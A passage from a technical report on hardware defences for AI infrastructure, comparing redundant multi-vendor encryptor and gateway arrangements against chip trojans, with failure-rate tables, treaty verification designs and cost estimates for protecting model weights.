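The table assumes that each maker's device has a 1 percent chance of containing a trojan, independently of the others, and is out of service 0.1 percent of the time. The 1 percent is only an example, since nobody knows the real figure.

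| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can get past it | Time out of service per year |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 9 hours |
| Two in series | 0.01% | 17 hours |
| Three with a perfect voter | 0.03% | 2 minutes |
| Two series pairs side by side | 0.01% | 2 minutes |

The voter is the weak point. If it were as complicated as the other devices, and as likely to fail or contain a trojan, the arrangement would be no better than a single device. It has to be much simpler, perhaps a small circuit that only compares a few signals. The three devices' outputs also have to match exactly. If their byte counters differ slightly, one device may pass a packet that another blocks for exceeding the cap.

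Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backup for encryptors that close the link when they fail. One possible answer is to install two pairs in parallel, each with one device from each maker in series, and switch traffic to the second pair when the first fails. The switch does not have to be trusted, because both routes have the full protection. But if both pairs could be active at once, each would have to be limited to half of the bandwidth cap, or an intruder could send data at twice the intended rate.

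These figures depend heavily on the devices being independent. Two devices might share a weakness because they contain the same IP block, come from the same foundry or repeat the same mistake in the specification. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a shared weakness, the risk for a series pair rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent. Making the devices independent therefore reduces risk more than adding a third or fourth device.

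A company could save money by writing the source code once and building it with two vendors' tools. This protects against a trojan in one vendor's chip or software, but not against an error in the shared code. Having two teams write the code separately would give better protection at roughly twice the design cost.

The extra hardware is affordable at the edge. A pair consisting of AMD's U45N and BittWare's IA-860m, which carries an Altera chip, would cost about $33,000, and 14 pairs would cost about $460,000. Designing and testing a separate second device would add $1.3 million to $16 million, based on the earlier estimates. Putting a second card beside every accelerator would add about another billion dollars or more. An operator would therefore probably have to accept one supplier there and rely on the edge devices to limit the damage.

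### Designs without a jointly trusted chip

In a treaty between two countries, the Secure Gateway Device doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, because each side checks the other's device. The countries can therefore buy from completely different supply chains.

Each country still has to trust its own device. If the operator's government put a trojan in the auditor's chip, the auditor might accept false hashes without noticing. This could happen if the auditor's country had no advanced foundry and had to buy from a factory that its rival could influence. Hashing needs little logic, so the auditor might do better with several slower chips from a factory it trusts than with one fast chip from a factory it doesn't.

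A company protecting its own weights could use the same idea by having two internal teams run devices from different makers and compare the results. However, the comparison may reveal a leak only after the data has left. A second device in series is a better defence against a thief who needs to succeed only once, because it can stop the data on the way out.
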